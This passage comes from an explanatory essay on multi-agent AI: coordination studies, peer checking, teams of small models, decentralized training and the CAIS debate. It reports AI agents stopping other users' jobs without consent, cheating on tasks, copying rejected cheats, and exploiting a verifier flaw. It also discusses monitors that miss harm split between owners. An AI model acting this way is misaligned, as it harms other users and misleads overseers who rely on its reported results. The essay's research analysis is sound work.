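| 2 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

Each researcher scores more by running both jobs, whatever the others do. But if all four do so, each gets 5.6 points instead of the 10 they would get if everyone ran only their urgent job. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. A single agent working for all four would run only the urgent jobs.

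The totals of 288 million and 100 million come from a scenario in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). *Worse Together* compares a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings. The table shows the results for three of these settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

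| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes waiting for a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

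Greed explains only part of this. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though those runs usually scored higher overall. When agents arranged meals and trips, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

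Each problem had a different remedy. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed meal and trip bookings with a rule that no agent could place an order while it had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% without the rule. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, well above its coordinator's score. Separate agents can therefore do at least as well as one, but someone has to work out which rule is missing.

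The comparison favours the coordinator because the coordinator receives every user's request in one memory, and real users may not want to share that much. The researchers also designed every scenario to make users compete for something scarce.

Agents can waste a shared resource even when their goals don't conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents chose between two resources after seeing the same record of an earlier success. They crowded onto the same one in all 24 trials. Similarly, copies of one model took the same first door in a maze.

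### Honest agents that can't arrange a meeting

Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested agents on a more ordinary job. A professor's agent had to find half an hour when the professor and all the teaching assistants were free, and each person's agent had access only to that person's calendar. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved it. These are the success rates over ten runs, with GPT-5.4 as the assistants' model:

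| How the agents communicated | Professor's model | 1 assistant | 3 assistants | 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, separate memory for each contact | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Private messages, separate memory for each contact | Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Private messages, one memory for all contacts | GPT-5.4 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Private messages, one memory for all contacts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
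| Group messages | GPT-5.4 | – | 90% | 60% |
| Group messages | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 90% | 80% |

The two zeros occurred because the Opus agent, when replying to one assistant, had no memory of its conversations with the others. It tended to begin sensibly, by asking everyone when they were free, but then couldn't combine their answers. With one memory for all its contacts, the same agent nearly always succeeded.

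Group messages greatly reduced communication but caused collisions, because agents started replying before seeing the latest message. For example, Alice's agent proposes Tuesday and Cara's asks for Wednesday. The others then switch to Wednesday just as Cara's agent accepts Tuesday.

Even two agents could be inefficient. When a student's agent and the professor's agent both used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange a meeting. Most were unnecessary, because the agents kept acknowledging each other after the booking. With several students, the professor's agent usually gave slots to whoever asked first and refused later requests, even when moving an earlier meeting could have made room. Smith's contract net had the same weakness.

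Ten runs per condition is a small sample. Better memory would fix some of these failures, but it wouldn't settle who may speak next, how many people must attend, or who can postpone the meeting. People who work together usually have habits or rules for these things, but agents that belong to different people may not share any.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Testing each agent separately can't guarantee that a group of them is safe. Suppose one program in an office empties a folder called "Finished" every night, and another moves each invoice there once the customer has paid. Either program would be harmless alone, because the first would delete only scraps that staff had thrown away, and the second would only move invoices to a different folder. Together they delete every paid invoice.

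Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use two kinds of agent to prove that agents that are harmless alone can be harmful together. A sender *αᵢ* sends the number *i* and stops. A receiver *βⱼ* does something harmful if it receives the number *j*, and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone, because the sender only sends a number and the receiver never gets one. A sender and receiver together are harmful exactly when *i* = *j*.

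It follows that there is no list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both of its members are on the list.

1. *α*₁ and *β*₂ are safe together, so both are on the list.
2. *α*₂ and *β*₁ are safe together, so both are on the list.
3. *α*₁ and *β*₁ are therefore both on the list, but together they are harmful.

The receiver contains a dormant harmful instruction, but the invoice programs show that two parts can cause harm together even when neither contains one. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result, that two agents can reach a forbidden goal by combining their abilities even when neither can reach it alone. As *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out, software engineers have known about the practical problem for decades, and they test features in combination as well as individually.

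These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that harm is likely. Checking a finite group as a whole is possible in principle, but the work grows very quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be in any of 1,000 situations, a group of ten has 10³⁰ possible combinations.

### When do agents check one another?

A common argument for having many agents is that they can check one another, so that if one makes a mistake or misbehaves, others will notice. The argument is sound under some conditions. Suppose an agent that looks for faults finds 70% of them. For illustration, these are the shares that would get past different groups of checkers:

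| Checkers | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One agent that always looks | 30% |
| Eight agents that always look and err independently | Under 0.01% |
| Eight agents that each look half the time | 3% |
| Eight agents that each look one time in ten | 56% |
| Eight agents that always look but all miss the same fifth of faults | 20% |

Independent checking is very effective, but if each of the eight agents mostly leaves the job to the others, the group misses more problems than a single agent that always checks. Shared blind spots also limit how much additional checkers help, and they are likely because language models make correlated errors.

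Copies of one model can still catch each other's cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a GPT-5.6 Luna agent rejected 171 of 172 cheats written for the kind of task on which Luna agents often cheated. Its job was to judge the code, and the fault was visible there. Srinivasan and colleagues' reviewers had a harder task, because each approved one part of a program that failed only when all the parts ran together. A reviewer needs to see everything the harm depends on, which may be the whole system.

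Finding a fault doesn't stop it from spreading either. Although the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. The reviewer would probably have rejected most of their work too, so the final product might have been safe, but the team would have wasted a lot of effort. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

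Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate warned against a cheat in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes a related problem, in which early judgments pass from agent to agent whether or not they are right. The checker also needs the power to act. Vaid mentions a group of research agents that reported a teammate's cheating to the others but had no way to stop it, whereas the safety lead in the sepsis job could change any part of the program.

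Checking is harder between agents with different principals, because a checker can't assume that the others are honest or will accept its verdict. In Chugh and colleagues' group meetings with five assistants, replacing one honest agent with one that kept making excuses cut the success rate from 60% to 10% when all the agents used GPT-5.4. Agents also accepted false claims that someone had cancelled an earlier appointment, sometimes after noting that they hadn't verified them.

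Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent have an identity that others can verify and keep a signed record of its conversations. The group would agree in advance on who may speak, how many members must take part and who can postpone a decision. An institution could later examine the records and withdraw access from agents that broke the rules. Strangers ordinarily rely on protections like these to cooperate, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the full system works for agents.

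Even honest monitors can miss harm that is split between owners. If one company's agent does the first half of something dangerous and another's does the second, each company's monitor sees only a harmless half. Franco and Gershenson note that a monitor able to read every agent's memory would not have this problem. To get that protection, the fifty hospitals would have to give one monitor access to all their agents' work, including any patient records the agents had read.

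## Can groups of smaller models match the strongest ones?

Any of the fifty hospitals could run a small open-weight model on its own computers, but a frontier model would usually do better work. Many copies of the small model, or a mixture of models from different makers, might make up the difference by working together. If neither is enough, the hospitals could pool their computers and train a stronger model.

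### Ten teams of ten

Park and colleagues compared one team with an equal number of separate agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested an intermediate design in which they split the agents into small teams that did not communicate with each other, and a verifier picked the best team's result.

Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 12 tasks included completing formal proofs, speeding up programs for graphics chips (GPUs), tracing groundwater pollution to its source and breaking into a web browser. Agents had 12 hours for each task, or six for the browser, and on most tasks a verifier scored their attempts as they worked. Team members shared a forum, where their instructions suggested posting clear successes and failures with the exact change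 and the score. No agent had an assigned role, and each decided for itself whether to read or post.

With 100 agents to spend, ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams of ten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing formal proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 | 188% |
| Speeding up an attention layer on a GPU | 11.8 | 16.5 | 40% |
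| Tracing groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 | 22% |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 81.5 | 95.1 | 17% |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 | 1% |
| Choosing which examples to label | 0.56 | 0.55 | −2% |
| Generating text with a single GPU program | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% |

The average gain over all 12 tasks was 27%, but it falls to about 12% without the proofs. Wang and colleagues also had only ten or eleven team runs for each task, so one lucky team can determine the figure for ten teams.

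### Why small teams beat single agents

A simple formula explains most of this. The expected best score from *N* independent samples is

*V* = *μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*),

where *μ* is the average score of one sample, *σ* is the standard deviation (how much scores vary from one sample to the next), and *a*(*N*) is how far the best of *N* samples typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. A sample can be one agent or a whole team.

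If scores follow a bell curve, *a*(*N*) is 0 for one sample, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. For large *N* it is close to √(2 ln *N*), which grows slowly. Going from 100 samples to 200 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation.

On the network task, one agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. A budget of 100 agents should therefore give:

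- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Choosing from 100 samples instead of ten adds less than one standard deviation, or about 11 points for these agents, while working in a team raised the average by 27. A single team of 100 gives only one sample, so *a*(*N*) is 0 and the team's expected score is just its average. That average would have to be above 92 to match ten teams of ten.

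The formula correctly predicted the direction of the gain on 9 of the 12 tasks. It does badly when scores don't follow a bell curve. For the advertisements, where some agents failed outright, it predicted that teams would do 28% worse, but they did slightly better. Its predictions also have no upper limit, so with 1,000 agents in teams of ten, it gives 100.3 for the network task, which is scored out of 100.

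Adding a second agent raised scores more than letting one agent work twice as long, at the same cost. On the network task, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12, while two agents sharing a forum for six hours averaged 57.4. But the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6, so the benefit in a team of two came from having a second attempt, not from talking. Talking helped in larger teams. One team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

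### The drop from 64 agents to 100

Wang and colleagues also ran single large teams on four tasks. On all four, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Copying probably contributed. In a nine-agent run on the groundwater task, one agent posted a new best solution, and within ten minutes six of its eight teammates had submitted the same one. Eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying quickly brings a small team up to the level of its best member, but it can leave 100 agents searching around one solution when a better one may exist elsewhere. Separate teams can't copy each other, so they are more likely to reach different solutions.

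The drop is less certain than the advantage of small teams, because the evidence for it is only seven scored runs with 100 agents, spread over four tasks. The forum's index also showed agents in the two largest team sizes only the newest 100 posts and any they hadn't read, while agents in small teams saw every post. Larger teams might work with a better forum. Ten is not always the best size either, since two teams of 50 both got the maximum score on the network task.

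### A manager that made teams worse

On three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work and collected the reports. The other nine agents could not communicate with each other. These teams did worse than both the forum teams and separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5.

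Workers had to wait for the manager, and a discovery reached the others only if the manager passed it on. The result is therefore strong evidence against sending everything through one agent, but weaker evidence against having anyone in charge. In AgentWorld, a coordinator improved a team whose members could also talk to each other. Kim and colleagues' centralized teams also did well on finance questions that split into separate parts. The optimisation tasks here don't need splitting, because every agent can work on the whole problem.

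Agents rarely chose a leader themselves. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 forum runs. In one of those runs, an agent took charge minutes after a teammate's breakthrough, divided up the search and settled an argument with a single test. The others followed it, and one spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting for permission to continue. The team came fourth out of ten teams of its size.

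### Ten small agents for the price of one large one

The comparison with a frontier model used equal spending. Wang and colleagues charged each small agent for its share of the GPUs, usually about $18 for 12 hours, so a team of ten cost about $180. They priced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the token at list prices. For the cost of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the small model's teams scored higher on four of eight tasks. The margins on three of those were:

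| Task | Best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Best of the small-model teams | Teams that the money bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 47.9 | 52.0 | 8 |
| Mapping rock from gravity measurements | 19.7 | 29.0 | 4 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 84.6 | 86.9 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol won on the other four, one of them by only 0.78 to 0.77. On the GPU task from the earlier table, one of its runs scored 20.2, while the best of ten small-model teams scored 16.5.

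The frontier model's scores were high but varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. On the network task, one run scored 83.0 and the best of five scored 84.6. The small model's teams varied more, so running several and keeping the best is more useful.

The small model wins on six tasks instead of four when cost is measured by token prices rather than GPU time. However, the price for GPT-5.6 Sol is an upper estimate, because Wang and colleagues assumed the highest charge wherever the records were incomplete. Two of the four wins based on GPU time are also by less than 10%, so the two models are better described as roughly level at equal cost.

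The result depends heavily on the verifier. On the proofs, the average small-model team scored 23.2 and the best of ten scored 54.8, so picking a team blindly would, on average, lose more than half of the best team's score. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent did better on the proofs than a single team. Proofs are an ideal case because a program can check them completely, whereas no program can score a hospital's diagnoses as they come in. Running more attempts also gives agents more chances to find a flaw in the verifier. Wang and colleagues had to discard runs on two GPU tasks because agents had found a known way to cheat the test.

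GPT-5.6 Sol also worked alone, while the small model worked in teams. Teams can help the frontier model too, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote Park and colleagues' digit recogniser. But the benefit may be smaller for strong models. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their study with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With 100 agents, teams did better on three of eight tasks, and most of the others were ties or had already reached the maximum score. Teams helped most on tasks that were still hard for the model. A company with a frontier model could therefore expect to gain from teams on the most difficult problems, where its lead matters most.

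Finally, the small model came from a large company. A hospital could store Qwen3.8-27B on a single large GPU, since 27 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 54 gigabytes, but it could not have trained the model. The study shows that people with modest budgets can get much more out of a model once someone else has trained it and made it available.

Open-weight models can also run in very large groups. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, describe how their company, Prime Intellect, used more than 2,000 agents to rewrite its coding program in two weeks. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used over 200 billion tokens. The company didn't run the same job with a frontier model, so we can't tell from this project how the two compare.

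### Mixing different models

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a group of different models should handle a wider range of questions. Junlin Wang, who led the parallel-teams study, had tried this in 2024 with a method called mixture-of-agents. Several models answer a question, other models read all the answers and write improved ones, and after a few rounds one model writes the final answer. Six open-weight models working this way scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. A language model graded the test by choosing between answers, so style may explain part of the advantage.

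In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues found that mixing different models was often unnecessary. When the best single model wrote several answers and then combined them itself, it scored 6.6 percentage points higher on that test than the mixed group. The weaker models in the group had added variety but lowered the quality of the answers the final model had to combine.

Whether variety is worth including a weaker model depends on how the group picks its answer. Suppose model A always solves the same 50% of problems. Model B solves only 30%, but two-thirds of those are problems A can't solve.

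| Group | With a verifier | Picking at random when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of A | 50% | 50% |
| A and B | 70% | 40% |

A verifier keeps every right answer a second model adds and discards its mistakes. Without a verifier, the second model's wrong answers often replace the first model's right ones. Real groups usually do better than picking among their members' answers at random, but on one of Hossain and colleagues' two question sets, three frontier judges beat a mixed panel.

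A strong model can also direct weaker ones instead of joining them as an equal. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each as the orchestrator of the same pool of small models from six companies. The orchestrator had to divide each task, choose a model for each part and combine the results. It could not use tools or answer by itself, and it saw only part of the task. The scores are averages over eight kinds of task, such as finding the cause of a computer failure or filling in a table from web searches.

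| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small models directed by GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |
| Small models directed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Small models directed by Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 40.6 |
| Small models directed by Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 25.2 |
| Best small model working alone | 24.4 |

The same workers did twice as well under GPT-5.4 as under a small orchestrator. With the small orchestrator, the group did barely better than one worker alone. A large open-weight orchestrator provided much of the benefit of using GPT-5.4. Gao and colleagues did not report how GPT-5.4 performed alone with full access to the tasks, so their results can't show whether the group matched it. The results do suggest that separately built models combine well when one of them is good at planning, as in Cursor's SQLite project.

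### Training one model over the internet

All these groups start from models that companies have already trained. People without a large data centre could avoid that dependence by training a model together, each contributing some computing power. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training all the machines must exchange corrections to the whole model after each batch of text. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years with a typical home connection.

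DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. It trains its copy alone for many steps, perhaps 100.
3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved since the start and sends those differences to the others.
4. Everyone averages the differences and applies the result, so all the copies are identical again.

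The DiLoCo paper found that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

The largest completed run in these accounts trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Participants took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed what they sent. From every 4,096 differences, each participant kept only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Compression cuts an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2, and the time to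 send it over a home connection from almost 11 hours to less than five minutes. Each participant saved what it had left out and added it to later updates, so small changes weren't permanently lost.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, so the organisers also needed protection against cheats. A validator program tested samples of the updates by measuring whether each one improved the model's text predictions. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped expose participants who had copied an update instead of computing their own.

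On standard tests, Covenant-72B came close to Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 to Llama's 65.6 on a broad knowledge test, and 80.6 to Llama's 84.3 on a common-sense test. These results are good evidence that the method works, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and frontier companies have since built much stronger models.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, according to a common rule of thumb. For Covenant-72B, that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with other runs, using the same rule for Orion-100B and Epoch AI's estimates for the rest. The GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures are especially uncertain.

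| Model | Where it was trained | Computing, in units of 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (2026) | Internet | 0.007 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 0.6 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, 2026) | Company | 58 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Company | 660 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Company | 5,000 |

Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, which came out eight months earlier. Even Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about 12 times as much as Covenant-72B.

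Companies in this field often announce records for parameter count, which can be misleading. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls that model's training run the largest of its kind over the open internet, but presents it as a demonstration of the system. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's training text. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, and promises to release a retrained version.

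Orion-100B is more interesting for how little hardware each participant needed. A DiLoCo participant needs enough memory to hold the entire model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Jack Clark (the co-founder of Anthropic, not the philosopher) puts the number of participants at about 20 in *ImportAI 449*. The Orion-100B run instead split the model into 16 parts, so each participant needed only one older GPU, at about $1.25 an hour. The machines then had to exchange data constantly, but compression reduced each transfer from 141 megabytes to 2, and the run reached about 65% of data-centre speed. However, all of its GPUs were in data centres, spread over five sites in the United States. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of such projects, reports a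 June 2026 run in which another company, Pluralis, trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on machines that included gaming computers.

It isn't clear that any of this saves money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for a standard way to compare the full cost of training a model over the internet with the full cost of training it in a data centre.

Pooled training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers can find enough computers this decade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the largest volunteer project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. That would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4,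 a 2023 model, in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, with equipment worth around $30 billion, would be enough for a frontier run, but its owners earn money by taking part, and a training project would need to offer something comparable.

A small group of institutions may have more use for these methods than a crowd of volunteers would. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US national laboratories jointly trained existing Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on research papers divided among the sites. Their system lets each site keep restricted data in place and share only model updates. Fifty hospitals could adapt an open-weight model the same way without sharing patient records, though they would still need someone to supply the model. Large companies can also use these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single training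 run across a dozen very large sites, which would distribute the computation without adding new owners.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

For now, most people who want a capable model of their own depend on companies that release one. The most recent measurement of how far these open-weight models trail closed ones is by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he took each open-weight model's score on a combined index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

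A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. An average over several releases is steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months between January 2026 and its measurement that May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

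The gap is larger in some fields. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months that summer. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* compares that estimate with six to ten months for most of 2025.

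Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly 30 times as much as Qwen3.8-27B, and needs a small cluster of expensive machines. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models, found a gap of about 4.4 months between the best open and closed models. But on a separate index, where the top model scored about 63, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 40. A hospital with one server is therefore much further behind than the 4.4-month figure implies, and would have to close the roughly 10-point gap by organising its agents well.

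Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on sale, but companies may have had equally good models for some time before then. No index of public models measures the gap between those models and unreleased ones, such as the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

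## Will the most capable AI be many cooperating systems or one?

Anyone who measures how far one model trails another assumes that capability belongs to single models. Some researchers expect the most capable AI to be a collection of specialized systems, none of which can do everything. Others expect general agents to take over the specialists' work. The debate began before language models could do much, and enough time has passed to check the early forecasts.

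### A world of services

In much of the early writing about advanced AI, a single agent pursues its own goals and improves itself until it far surpasses people. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought this picture had too much influence. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an alternative called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, with bounded time and resources. A superb translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when it has translated the text, so it would gain nothing from acquiring money or resisting shutdown.

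The services can become comprehensive because one of them develops new services. Suppose a city wants a program to plan its bus routes. One service interprets the request, others propose, build and test designs, and another monitors the finished program. AI research consists of similar tasks, so automating them could make AI improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS means much the same as the "G" in AGI, or artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any task people routinely do. He wanted to show that nobody has to put all that ability into one agent.

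He argues that people value AI for the jobs it does, and that no job needs every skill. A general agent would also need to contain everything the services do, so packing it all into one program would hide the complexity without removing it. Separate parts are easier to control because engineers can test each one alone, limit the information it receives, and have independently built systems check each other's work for faults.

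Drexler thought someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, and that good services would make building them easier. But he expected the services to come first, so that general agents would add little to what the services could already do.

### The case for agents

Holden Karnofsky made a related proposal to build AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people away from such tools. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. People may also become the weak point. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as partners, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human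 errors, even misclicks, were increasingly deciding games. The human partners now mostly prepare openings.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose which examples to study, how long to think and what experiment to run next. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

Gwern makes a strong argument that people will want AI that can act without a person approving every step, but Drexler's services can do that too. For example, a chess program makes its own moves and stops when the game ends. Gwern's argument therefore doesn't show that one agent has to do every job.

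In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) challenges the division of labour more directly. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argues that many tasks are hard to divide cleanly. To write the critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. It isn't obvious how a service that understood Drexler would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays.

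Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might have many parts, but he doubts that parts whose jobs people choose could compete with parts whose roles emerge from training. People use the same faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system. An overseer would also have to combine the services for each new job. It would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans, so it would look a lot like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

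Drexler treats coordination as one more service. He also thinks people will keep making the most important decisions, since these usually allow time to compare advice. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they mainly disagree about how well the divided version would perform, which experiments can help answer.

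### One model, many copies

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) describes getting the impression from Drexler's work that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, companies trained large general models and adapted them.

Drexler conceded much of this in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a 2023 retrospective. He had imagined specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this significantly weakened his argument about complexity, and that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He kept the rest of his position, arguing that generality makes specialisation easier because a company can fit a general model to a narrow job with a prompt or some extra training. He still knew of no persuasive case for powerful unitary agents.

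In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, readers disagreed about whether copies of the same model count as one AI or many. One side argued that all the copies of GPT-4 are one AI, because they have the same training and much the same values and so have little reason to form rival factions. The other side replied that different prompts give copies different aims, and that copies don't automatically act together.

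Later experiments partly support both views. In practice, copies of one model resemble a single system in their habits and errors, but each copy has its own information. In a maze, copies tended to try the same door first. But each had only the information it had seen or received in a message, and the coders in the sepsis experiment often left safety to one another.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take up Drexler's idea of distributed capability in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general. For a financial report, one agent might find news and company filings, another might extract the figures, a third might analyse them with code, and an orchestrator would then write the summary. A large enough network could cover everything people do, even if nobody planned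 it.

Such a network might emerge without a clear starting point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks, across a wide range of subjects, that no member can solve alone, and whether some agents settle into a tightly connected core.

Their economic argument is that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. For example, a frontier model might cost 20 cents per request, while a small model costs 1 cent and handles 90% of requests adequately. A router, which decides where each request goes, could try the small model first and send only the failures to the frontier model. The average cost would be 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 cents per request, provided that the system can recognise the failures.

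The argument also rests on dispersed knowledge. In a market, prices coordinate people who each know mainly their own needs and costs, which no central planner could easily collect. Similarly, a hospital's agent might have records of which beds are free and which nurses are on leave, while a more capable model elsewhere lacks them.

Both points are good reasons to expect many agents, but weaker reasons to expect the most capable AI to be a patchwork. The router in the example still sends the hardest requests to the frontier model, and the hospital could give that model access to its records.

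#### Rules for a market of agents

No developer could test a patchwork in advance if nobody built it as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to regulate how agents deal with each other, inside a market that connects to the outside world only through monitored channels. Their proposals include:

| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has a cryptographic ID tied to a legal owner |
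| Bond | An agent deposits money before a high-stakes job and loses it for malicious or negligent work |
| Pollution fee | Adding redundant data to a shared database costs more than adding something new |
| Circuit breaker | A sudden surge of activity triggers a slowdown or a halt |
| Capability limit | An agent or group that gains ability or computing power too quickly goes into quarantine |
| Anti-monopoly measures | Taxes and inspections apply to any agent, group or owner that gathers too much power |

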